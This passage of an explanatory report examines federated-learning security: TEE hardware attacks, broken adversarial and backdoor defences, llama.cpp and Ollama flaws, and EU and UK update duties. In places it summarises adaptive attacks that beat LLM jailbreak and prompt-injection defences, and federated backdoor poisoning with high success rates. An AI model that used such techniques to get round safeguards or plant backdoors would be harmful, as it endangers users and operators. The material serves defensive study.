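Google then compared an English model from the new system with the one already in use, on 3.5 million phones per group. The new model reduced $\rho$ from 0.641 to 0.215, with no significant change in typing speed or in how often people corrected words. At a $\delta$ of one in 10 billion, the earlier formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one. For an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the limit on the true-positive rate falls from about 41% to 1%. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

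This is strong evidence that better privacy doesn't have to make a keyboard worse, but it comes from Google's own tests of small models. The new system had trained models with up to 10 million parameters, far fewer than a modern large language model has.

### Attacks on the hardware

The guarantee also depends on attackers being unable to extract the processor's secrets. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a device called an *interposer* between a server's processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4 memory. The third, TEE.fail, worked on the newer DDR5, with a device that can be built from ordinary electronic parts for under $1,000.

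TEE.fail exploits the way Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory. Writing the same value to the same location always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can tell when a secret value repeats without reading it. They can use such patterns to work out a key.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted keys from both companies' current TEEs. In some cases, these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report about what software a machine is running. The researchers also used the keys to bypass Nvidia's protection for graphics processors.

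Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither intended to issue a fix. Manufacturers generally exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs are designed to prevent, and Eichner and colleagues exclude them too. This exclusion is reasonable if the main threat is a remote hacker, but it is less reassuring for a phone user who wants protection from the company running the servers, since that company may have physical access to them.

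*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that requires no physical access to the server. Milan was the first generation of AMD's server processors to support SEV-SNP, the TEE technology that Google's system also uses. The attacker must control the server's main software and be able to replace its firmware, which a data-centre operator can do remotely.

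AMD's design is supposed to stop attackers from passing off old, insecure firmware as new. The chip starts with a secret *root seed* and hashes it repeatedly to make a different signing secret for each firmware version. With three versions, for example, it might hash the seed once for version 3, twice for version 2 and three times for version 1. Someone who breaks into version 1 can't reverse the hashing to get the secret for version 3, but anyone who has the root seed can compute the secrets for all versions.

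Shen and Qin got the root seed in two stages. They first loaded their own code onto the chip's security processor through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked reading certain *fuses*, which store permanent settings in the chip, but had not properly blocked writing to them. They could therefore extract the seed either by writing in their own approval key and loading malicious firmware marked as a newer version, or by recovering the seed one bit at a time.

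With the seed, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version, so even a client that insists on the latest update would accept it. Shen and Qin reported the first stage to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April, and have published code for the whole attack. AMD acknowledged the first stage and published a security brief after an embargo that ended on 12 May.

The access policy that Daly and colleagues describe sets a minimum version for AMD's firmware, but this attack can falsify the reported version. A dishonest operator with a vulnerable chip could claim to run the approved program, get the decryption keys and read the uploaded text. The public log would show nothing unusual, because it records which programs Google has approved, not whether a particular report is genuine. Daly and colleagues don't say which generation of AMD processors Google uses, so it isn't clear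 whether this attack would work on Gboard. They acknowledge that current TEEs have known weaknesses.

Eichner and colleagues argue that such a breach requires both a hardware flaw and an operator willing or forced to exploit it. This makes the new system safer than one that relies only on trust in the operator. But Shen and Qin's attack assumes a hostile operator, which leaves the hardware as the only barrier.

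### Adding cryptography to the hardware

Google's researchers expect more flaws of this kind. Their paper, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), describes a system that keeps individual data encrypted even inside the TEE. The system collects statistics for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content.

In a simplified example, one phone adds a secret key of 40 to its value of 3 and sends 43. Another adds a key of 21 to its value of 5 and sends 26. The server adds the messages to get 69, and a small group of other phones helps it remove the combined key of 61, which leaves the total, 8. Nobody has to reveal either key separately. The real protocol uses more complex encryption and also adds noise to the total.

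Each phone sends its data in a single message, so it doesn't have to stay online for several rounds, as older forms of secure aggregation required. Gascón and Raykova say that this requirement had limited the use of those older forms. Phones occasionally serve in the group that helps with decryption.

The SafetyCore design would protect individual values even if an attacker could read the TEE's memory. The Gboard training system lacks this extra protection because its TEEs decrypt people's data to compute gradients. Gascón and Raykova say they are still looking for ways to support more kinds of computation.

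### Why attacks on live systems could go unnoticed

A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody has attacked a live system. An attacker who only analyses what a server or client receives leaves no trace for others to notice, and a backdoor may stay hidden until someone uses its trigger.

Outside researchers can test only some parts of these systems. Suliman and Leith could take a model from an app, and Shen and Qin could attack a server in their own laboratory, but they couldn't watch what a company did with real updates. Google's public log makes some misuse easier to detect, such as approval of a program that releases too much data, but it doesn't reveal a stolen attestation key. If a hospital or bank consortium has no such log, outsiders may have to rely entirely on its members to detect and report attacks.

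## The case for security updates after deployment

An operator that might never notice an attack can't wait for one before improving its defences. Some researchers conclude that a deployed system needs security updates for as long as it runs. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers test a defence against the attacks they know.
2. Once the system is running, attackers can study the defence and design new attacks around it.
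3. A system that never changes stays open to each new attack from the day someone finds it.
4. Its protection therefore decays unless someone keeps renewing it.

*Position* (2024) criticises research on adversarial examples for treating the defended model as fixed after deployment and for giving no guidance on what to do once an attack succeeds. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a typical case in which a company releases a model trained to withstand known image alterations, and a research group later publishes a new kind that fools it. Attackers can use the new alteration until the company updates the model, so the paper looks for quick updates that add the new protection without losing the old.

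Step 2 is especially easy in federated learning because an attacker who joins as a client can practise the attack on their own copy of the model and client software.

### The record of broken defences

Researchers have been breaking defences against adversarial examples for about a decade. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting them. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and broke the seven that relied on *obfuscated gradients*. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this history as a persistent cycle. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences broken in total, though they count eight for the 2018 study instead of seven.

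An obfuscated gradient hides the direction an attacker needs without making the model harder to fool. In the earlier stop-sign example, the attacker used the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each of four pixels. Suppose the defender now rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack formula gives no direction. But the attacker can compute the model's gradient without the rounding and use it to change each pixel by 0.2. The pixels become (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7), which rounding doesn't change, and the score falls from 1 to −0.6.

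Some newer defences run each image through a generative model to clean it before classification. Computing the exact gradient through all the cleaning steps takes so much memory that these defences are hard to test properly. According to *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), these defences are particularly vulnerable to an attacker who computes the gradient accurately.

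Some defences withstand adaptive tests, which use attacks designed for the defence being tested. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers defences against patches that attackers add to a scene to mislead object-recognition software. A defence called PAD remained robust, although another, SAC, was easy to bypass. The paper attributes PAD's robustness partly to its complex model, which makes attacks hard to optimise. That is a weak reason for confidence, because gradients that were hard to use also protected the seven defences of 2018 until someone found a way round them.

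Adversarial training has held up better and still withstands attacks designed for it, but it doesn't carry over to other kinds of alteration, scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on normal inputs. Randomised smoothing also remains sound. It classifies many noisy copies of an input to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the result. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that even changes people can't see are typically larger than this.

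The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences meant to stop people from tricking these models into harmful answers or actions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Fenaux and colleagues re-tested seven backdoor defences on CIFAR-10 with an attack designed for each. One or two malicious clients out of 20 broke most of them, and the most resistant, Multi-Metrics, failed with four. With eight malicious clients, the backdoors reached success rates near 100% while accuracy on normal images stayed high. The attackers knew the defence and saw every honest update, which most real attackers could not do.

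Many defences were tested under easy conditions. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on poisoning defences. About 30% used only MNIST, a dataset on which models already resist poisoning, and 40% used simplistic attacks. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, exposed failures in recent defences when client participation was realistic or attackers adapted their triggers. It also confirmed that older methods are still sufficient under some conditions.

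Careful testers can miss attacks too. NegLS is a defence against *model inversion*, which uses a finished model to reconstruct what its training images looked like. Earlier researchers tried several changes to the attack, including different error functions and learning rates. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), they missed a weakness in NegLS because they never combined a higher learning rate with one particular error function.

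This record supports the first two steps of the argument better than the last. The broken defences were weak from the start, and harder tests before release would have exposed many of them. An update helps only if the new defence is better than the old one, so an operator that adopted the 13 defences broken in 2020 one after another would have updated constantly and gained very little. The better reason to plan for updates is that no operator can know which attacks its tests have missed.

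### Guarantees that cover future attacks

A proof doesn't depend on which attacks its designers knew. Under differential privacy, for example, an attack invented in 2040 will face the same $\varepsilon$ as one from today. This is the best reply to the argument for continual updates, and it is correct for the mathematical procedure in the proof. A running system can still stop matching that procedure:

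- A software update might introduce a bug into the code that clips updates or adds noise.
- Someone might break the hardware, as Shen and Qin did with AMD's root seed.
- A parameter might no longer be suitable. For example, a limit of five colluding clients may be too low after a consortium doubles in size.
- An assumption might become false, as would happen to Diffie–Hellman key agreement if someone built a large quantum computer.

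A proof may also contain an error, like the uniqueness theorem that left out the condition on the bias, or it may be correct but too narrow to be useful, as with randomised smoothing.

The defences in this table therefore need different kinds of maintenance:

| Defence | What holds against future attacks | What can go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The limit set by $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | The total $\varepsilon$, after retraining; the code |
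| Secure aggregation | Secrecy of individual updates, within the limits of the proof | The cryptography; the assumed number of colluders; the code |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of an update's size | The size limit | The cryptography; the choice of limit; the code |
| Certified voting | Certified answers, up to a stated number of dishonest clients | The assumed number; the checks against fake clients |
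| Median, trimmed mean and MultiKrum | A limit on the error of the average, under the proof's assumptions | The assumed number of dishonest clients; how much clients' data differ |
| Adversarial training | No guarantee | The kinds of alteration it covers |
| Filters for suspicious updates | No general guarantee | The patterns they look for; any trusted data they use |
| Client checks for rigged models | No guarantee | The patterns they look for |
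| Quantisation, pruning and small amounts of noise | No useful guarantee | Their strength against better gradient inversion |
| Trusted execution environments | No guarantee once the hardware fails | Chips, firmware and attestation keys |
| Query limits and watermarks | No general guarantee | Their strength against new ways of copying models or removing marks |

For the first five, an operator mainly has to maintain the code and check that the assumptions still hold. For the others, it also has to keep looking for new attacks.

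### What an operator can update

A federated system has many owners, so the person who finds a flaw often can't install the fix everywhere. Who has to act depends on the part that needs to change:

| Part | Who must act | What happens with clients that lag |
|---|---|---|
| Client software | The developer releases it, and phone owners or hospital staff install it | They keep the old flaw |
| Server software | The operator | Usually nothing, but they can't take part if the message format has changed |
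| Aggregation rule | The operator, with the members' agreement in a consortium | Usually nothing, unless the new rule needs new cryptography on the client |
| Clipping and noise | The operator, or every client if clients add the noise | They may send updates with too little noise |
| Keys and attestation lists | The operator and the chip manufacturer issue them, and clients fetch them | They may keep trusting a stolen key |
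| The model | The operator retrains it or restores an old version, and clients download it | They keep using a faulty model |

The server can refuse clients with old software, but then it loses their data. If people with old phones are also older or poorer than average, the model will learn less about them. A dishonest client can also lie about its version unless attestation proves what it is running.

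Clients that lag behind on updates can weaken everyone's privacy when all clients share in adding the noise. In the earlier example, 10,000 clients each added noise of 0.1, which made 10 in total. If 2,000 of them run an old version that adds none, the total falls to about 8.9 and each round's privacy loss $\rho$ rises by 25%. With secure aggregation, the server can't detect which updates lack noise. A careful operator would therefore set the noise high enough to make up for the clients it expects to lag.

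Fixing a flaw doesn't make a stolen key stop working, so keys need their own update. After researchers found two flaws in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to language models, users had to install a fix. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* also reports advice to replace any keys that intruders might have reached and to look for copies of LiteLLM inside other products. Attestation keys have the same problem on a larger scale. Requiring newer firmware doesn't stop an attacker who has an AMD chip's root seed, so clients have to stop trusting the affected chips. A phone that misses this change may keep encrypting its data for a compromised server.

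### Removing a client's influence

If a client turns out to be dishonest, or a patient withdraws consent, the operator may want to remove what the model learned from their data. The simplest remedy is a *rollback* to a version from before the client joined. If the client first took part in round 400 of 1,000, the operator restores the model from round 399 and loses everything the honest clients have contributed since. The operator can then repeat the lost rounds without that client, if the others still have their data and are willing to take part.

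*Federated unlearning* is meant to give a similar result with less work. One approach subtracts the client's recorded updates from the model. In the toy example, client A's numbers average 2 and client B's average 6. With FedSGD and a step size of 0.5, the shared weight moves from 0 to 1.5 to 2.25 in two rounds. If B had never taken part, the weight would have moved from 0 to 1 to 1.5.

Suppose the server deletes B's two updates and counts A's in full. A's first update moves the weight by 1 and its second by 0.25. The total is 1.25 instead of the correct 1.5 because A computed its second update from a weight that B had already moved. In a real model, B's influence could spread through the other clients' updates for hundreds of rounds, so deleting B's own updates may not remove a backdoor.

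Subtraction also conflicts with confidentiality. It requires the server to keep every client's individual updates, which gradient inversion could later turn back into data. Secure aggregation prevents the server from keeping these updates, so the server must retrain the model or roll it back instead.

Checking that unlearning has worked is also hard. Nasr and colleagues list unlearning among the fields in which stronger attacks have broken published methods, though they don't discuss federated unlearning. A removed client may also return. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites work on malicious clients that reconnect with a new strategy, so removal needs identity checks to be effective.

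### Ten flaws in llama.cpp

Many security updates fix ordinary programming errors, and these errors seem endless. *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) quotes security professionals on the race to find and patch them: "We're going to be doing this forever".

*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, August 2026) describes ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, an open-source engine that many programs use to run language models on people's own computers. llama.cpp isn't federated learning software, but like every federated client, it loads models that someone else supplied. One risk Tokarev and Itach examined was code that uses the sizes stated in a model file without checking them against the file's actual length. A malicious file can then make the program read or write memory it shouldn't. If a federated client had this kind of flaw, a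 malicious server could attack the client's machine as well as its data.

Tokarev and Itach reported the first of the ten flaws in July 2025, and the project closed that report in January 2026 without a fix. They couldn't complete the disclosure process with the project's maintainers, so they turned to VulnCheck, a security company that can assign official identifiers to vulnerabilities. On 1 June 2026, five of the flaws were still unpatched in the build they checked, and they published their own patches for those five.

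Even a fix in the original project doesn't reach every user. Dozens of projects had copied llama.cpp's official Android example, including a flaw that let one part of an app delete data another part was still using. The maintainers replaced the example in December 2025, but each project that copied it has to replace its own copy.

Updates can also introduce flaws. Four days after that replacement, the maintainers added a feature that unloads an idle model to save memory. It contained two of the ten vulnerabilities, because the server could delete the model while still handling a request. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports another critical vulnerability, disclosed in November 2026. It affected only builds b11450 to b12657, so older builds didn't have it. The maintainers had released a fix two days before the disclosure, and ThreatRoundup's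 *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no public exploit.

Standard tests miss some of these errors. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) describes a University of Maryland tool that sends many overlapping requests to the software that serves language models. The tool found 16 vulnerabilities in two widely used systems, and the developers confirmed ten of them. In some cases, one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. Testing one request at a time wouldn't reveal this. A federated server also handles many clients at once, so it seems sensible to test it the same way.

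Attackers exploit few of the flaws that researchers find. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026, and that 14 of them (1.3%) had confirmed attacks. But attackers are getting faster. The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year, apparently counting only flaws that attackers did exploit. About 23% of first attacks came on or before the day of disclosure, too early for most users to have installed a patch. An operator should therefore first fix the flaws that attackers can easily reach, and have some protection that doesn't depend on patching.

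### What an update can't undo

An update can't take back gradients that someone has already recorded, and those gradients can become more useful to an attacker as search methods improve. For example, an attacker who stored gradients before Fan and colleagues developed FedLeak could now run FedLeak on them.

An honest operator can delete its records, but clients can't check that it has. Eavesdroppers and dishonest operators won't delete theirs.

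Clients therefore need enough protection when they send their model updates. Differentially private noise added before sending limits every later attack on the recorded copy. If the client added too little noise, a later security update can't add more to that copy. This matters most for data that stay sensitive for decades, such as genetic test results.

### How updates expose new data

Retraining can also leak data, because an attacker can compare the old model with the new one. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, showed that an outsider can do this without seeing any weights:

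1. The attacker sends the same 100 inputs to the model before and after an update. For a model with ten classes, the changes in its answers form a list of 1,000 numbers.
2. On its own computers, the attacker trains a similar model and updates it in 10,000 different ways, each time noting the new data and the resulting changes.
3. It trains a second network to work out the new data from the changes.
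4. It applies that network to the changes in the real model.

When the update contained a single new example, the attack identified its label 96% of the time on CIFAR-10, 97% on a set of location records and 68% on MNIST, compared with about 10%, 29% and 10% for random guessing. The attack could also roughly reconstruct the new example, and the reconstruction was closer to it than a random example with the same label.

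The attack became much weaker as the updates grew. With 100 new CIFAR-10 images, it identified the most common label 29% of the time, almost three times the rate of random guessing. The main experiments assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had similar data, and that the operator updated the model using only the new examples. A company that retrains on millions of records would reveal less about each one.

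Insiders can learn more because they can compare the weights directly, as in Shrikanth and colleagues' client attack. Unlearning may create the same risk, since the difference between the models before and after a removal depends on the removed data.

### The privacy cost of retraining

Differential privacy limits what these comparisons reveal, but the losses from successive models add up. Suppose each new model costs every participant a $\rho$ of 0.1, and $\delta$ is one in a million. By the earlier formula, the totals for someone whose data go into every model are:

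| Models trained on the same person's data | Total $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ | Noise needed to keep $\varepsilon$ at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | Unchanged |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 2 times as much |
| 12 | 1.2 | 9.3 | 3.5 times as much |

Retraining every month for a year therefore raises $\varepsilon$ from 2.5 to 9.3. The operator can add more noise to each model, but that makes the model less accurate. The operator can also divide people into three groups and train on one group each month, in rotation. Each person's data then go into four models a year instead of twelve, which keeps the total $\varepsilon$ at 5.1 but leaves each model with a third of the data.

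Other updates need not add to the total privacy loss. Fixing the client software or replacing a key doesn't use anyone's data, and restoring a model that attackers have already seen reveals nothing new about the people whose data trained it. Operators should therefore be able to release security fixes separately from newly trained models. If every fix has to wait for the next model, they must either leave flaws open or accept more privacy loss.

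### A maintenance cycle

In practice, maintenance involves monitoring, adaptive testing, disclosure, staged release and rollback, and the evidence for these is uneven.

An operator can monitor public reports of flaws in the software it uses, and VulnCheck's figures are a good reason to do so quickly. Monitoring the training is less reliable because backdoors and passive spying are hard to notice.

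Adaptive testing has the best evidence. Besides the studies above, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests of eight defences against three attacks that hide instructions in material a language model processes. Attacks adapted to the defence worked at least as well as the originals in 16 of the 24 combinations. The originals worked better in the other eight, so testers should also try the original attacks.

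The evidence on disclosure comes from individual cases. Ollama, a popular program built on llama.cpp, had a flaw that could expose keys and other users' conversations. Its developers fixed it fairly quickly but didn't label the release as a security update, so many users saw no urgency. According to @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026), a request for an official identifier then went unanswered for months. During that time, security scanners that rely on these identifiers couldn't flag vulnerable copies, and about 300,000 copies may have been reachable from the internet. One of the ten llama.cpp flaws had a similar delay. Tokarev and Itach found it patched on 1 June 2026, but OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) gives 6 August as the record's publication date. A federated operator could avoid part of this problem by telling its clients directly which fixes are urgent.

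In a staged release, a small share of clients gets the update first so that the operator can catch mistakes early. *SecureCAI* (2026), a proposal for protecting language-model assistants, combines staged releases with tests against past attacks. It acknowledges that a truly new attack may succeed before the system adapts, and it doesn't show how much the staging helps. In federated learning, clients temporarily hold different models during a staged model release, so a client that compares models to detect a malicious server would raise a false alarm unless the operator publishes fingerprints of both versions in advance.

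Clients also have to verify that an update is genuine. Ollama's Windows updater called a function that should have checked the digital signature on each download but did nothing, so anyone who could control the response to an update request could install their own program. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* (2026) reports that the researchers contacted Ollama in January and received one acknowledgement but no further reply. The Polish security agency CERT Polska published a warning on 29 April. In a federated system, an updater like this could give an attacker control of every client at once, which would defeat most of the defences in the table above.

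The case for keeping a rollback ready rests on practical reasoning rather than experiments. If a new release fails, the operator can restore the last version that worked, but this also restores that version's flaws. Attackers may try to force clients back to a vulnerable version. The operator can guard against forced downgrades by signing the restored code as a new release with a higher version number, so clients can keep refusing lower-numbered releases.

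## Legal duties to update, and what practitioners report

Much of this maintenance is becoming a legal duty in the European Union, mainly under the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It binds *manufacturers*, meaning anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge.

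### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a *support period*. This has to reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and it lasts at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. During that time, the manufacturer must:

- fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally supply the security updates free of charge
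- release security updates separately from changes in functionality, where technically feasible
- test the product's security regularly
- distribute updates securely and, for most consumer products, install them automatically unless the user opts out
- publish details of the flaws it has fixed and run a process for reporting new ones.

Each update must stay available for ten years or the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

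The rule on separate updates suits federated learning because a software fix then doesn't have to wait for a retrained model. The rule on secure distribution would presumably prohibit an updater like Ollama's, which never checked the signatures on its downloads.

The Act's duty to provide updates can end while a system is still in use. If a manufacturer reasonably expects five years of use and a hospital keeps the software for eight, the hospital has no right to updates in the last three. The manufacturer must state the end date for updates at purchase, so a consortium can at least plan for it.

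Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless someone *substantially modifies* them afterwards. A security update doesn't normally count as a substantial modification, but a change does if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters its intended purpose. A keyboard model retrained every month to do the same job would probably not count, while one that started inferring users' health from their typing probably would. These examples are an interpretation, since the Act doesn't mention federated learning. The Act also defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a file of model weights supplied by itself is a product.

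### Reporting attacks since September 2026

One part of the Act is already in force and has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting products they sold before then. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the reporting website that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened that day.

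| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* cites European Commission guidance that a manufacturer is "aware" once it is reasonably certain that an attack or incident has happened. The manufacturer may investigate first, but must do so as soon as possible. It must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves.

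A flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't have to be reported. That would exclude nearly all of the AI-discovered vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's count.

The reporting duty seems to miss several of the attacks in federated learning. It applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited a flaw without the system owner's permission. A client that quietly analyses successive models leaves no such evidence. A server operator that reconstructs data from updates on its own computers is the system owner, so it needs no one else's permission. By contrast, an attacker who slipped malicious code into the channel for client updates would cause a severe incident, and the Act's introductory text gives almost exactly this example.

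### Article 15 of the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act deals mainly with ordinary software security. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers attacks on models, but only for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises the duty as an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle. That implies maintenance after release, although Article 15 sets no support period or deadline for patches.

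The paragraph on attacks, as reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks.

The paragraph's wording fits federated learning badly in two ways. It describes model poisoning as an attack on "pre-trained components used in training", whereas a dishonest client in federated learning sends a false update during training. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a client has permission to take part, and the server's operator may be the company that has to comply. A court could still decide that a client's permission to send updates doesn't extend to false ones, but it would be harder to read the paragraph as protection against a curious operator.

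Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A model that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard is probably not high-risk, and the list's entry on credit scoring explicitly excludes fraud detection. Article 15 may therefore not cover two of the best-known uses of federated learning.

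The two laws overlap for high-risk AI products. Such a product counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The risk assessment must then cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

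The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* on 31 January 2025. The code is voluntary, as techUK's *Government responds to call for views* notes. It has 13 principles, addressed mainly to developers and system operators. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) equates these two groups with the AI Act's providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use it.

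Under Principle 11, developers should provide security updates and patches and notify system operators of them, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Another law firm, Ashurst, adds that developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it before it goes live. Testing would catch some of the flaws that updates introduce, like the two in llama.cpp's feature for unloading idle models.

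The code also covers problems that a developer can't patch. HackerOne's *Cyber Security of AI* quotes what appears to be an earlier draft, which told developers to alert customers and other developers in such cases. That seems useful for federated learning, because a patch can't take back a gradient that someone has already recorded.

Under other principles in ETO AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, operators of a federated system would need to regularly review and update their list of expected threats, including attacks specific to AI. They should also monitor how the system behaves over time.

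DSIT planned to submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published that standard, TS 104 223, in April 2025. Like other technical standards, it binds an organisation only if a law or contract requires compliance. For example, a hospital consortium could include the standard in its contract with a software supplier.

### When the maker, the operator and the clients are different bodies

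These rules are easiest to apply to a company that makes a keyboard app and also runs the training server. The company is the app's manufacturer, so the client software on the phone falls under the Cyber Resilience Act. The server's status is less clear, because the Act covers remote processing only if the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product would lose one of its functions without that processing. A keyboard can still suggest words when its training server is switched off, so the company could argue that the server falls outside the Act.

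Suppose a software company sells a federated learning package, a university runs the server, and five hospitals train and use the model. The table is an interpretation of how the rules would divide the work, assuming that the model is high-risk and that the UK code is also in use.

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Article 15 of the AI Act | UK code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Manufacturer: supplies updates and reports exploited flaws | No direct duty unless it also markets the model as its own | Developer: supplies updates and notifies operators |
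| University | User of the package | Provider, if it supplies the finished model under its own name | Developer of the model and operator of the server |
| Hospitals | Users of the package | Deployers of the model; no separate duty as training clients | Operators of the model |

The Act obliges the company to supply an update but doesn't oblige the university or the hospitals to install it. The EU's NIS2 directive requires important organisations, which can include hospitals, to manage cybersecurity risks. The consortium would still be wise to set a deadline in its own agreement for installing fixes.

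If the university substantially modifies the package and supplies its version commercially, it takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects the whole product's security. If the members write the software themselves and use it only internally, the Act may not apply, because nobody has put a product on the market.

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices, which have their own EU rules. A diagnostic model might therefore fall outside the Act even if the Act covers the general-purpose software used to train it.

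Someone who publishes an open-source library without earning money from it is generally not a manufacturer under the Act. But if the software company builds that library into its package, it has to fix the library's flaws in its own product, report them to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. A company that sold a product containing llama.cpp couldn't just wait for the maintainers to fix a flaw, since they closed one report without a fix. Organisations that support commercially used open-source projects will have lighter duties from December 2027, and the Act exempts them from fines.

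### Whether updates and models are personal data

Data protection law is separate from these security rules and applies to an update or a model if it counts as personal data. In 2025, staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor (which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data) and of Spain's data protection authority examined this in *Federated Learning*, not to be confused with the 2024 survey of the same name. The paper states that it is not a policy position of the Supervisor.

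Its answer is that nobody should assume updates or models are anonymous. The *controller*, the body that decides why and how to use the data, must assess case by case whether someone could extract information about a person from what the parties exchange or from the finished model. If so, the controller needs appropriate safeguards. Either way, training on each client's device needs a legal basis if it uses personal data, even though the data never leave the device.

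The paper describes reconstructing training data from updates as difficult and perhaps impossible in most cases. That is reasonable when secure aggregation reveals only the sum of many clients' updates, but too optimistic when an update comes from a single example passed through a linear layer, because the server can recover the example by dividing one part of the update by another. It may also be hard to call a finished medical model anonymous, since Knolle and colleagues could tell almost perfectly whether some patients' data had been used in training.

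The paper also says that the controller should determine the risk of leakage when setting up the system. One assessment at the start isn't enough if attacks keep improving. A hospital that tested its updates against older image attacks might have found no recognisable pictures, but the same updates could fail a test with FedLeak. It would make sense to repeat the assessment whenever a much stronger attack appears, and to keep the results so that later assessors can see which attacks the hospital tried.

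The paper suggests safeguards including secure aggregation, trusted execution environments and differential privacy. It also suggests looking for unusual updates to detect poisoning, but doesn't discuss how this conflicts with secure aggregation. Because of that conflict, a controller has to choose between the two or use more complex cryptography that allows both.

### What practitioners report

Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations about how they secured their machine-learning systems. Interviewees at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools, and poisoning was their most common concern. The researchers concluded that practitioners were not equipped to prevent, detect or respond to attacks. A proper response would include being able to repair a model.

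*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had faced and the attacks that worried them. It found no characteristic that predicted which organisations had been exposed to threats. Organisations that had been more exposed, or that more strongly expected to become targets, had put more defences in place. Practitioners' existing knowledge of machine-learning security also influenced how they perceived the threat, so their answers about risk partly reflect what they already know.

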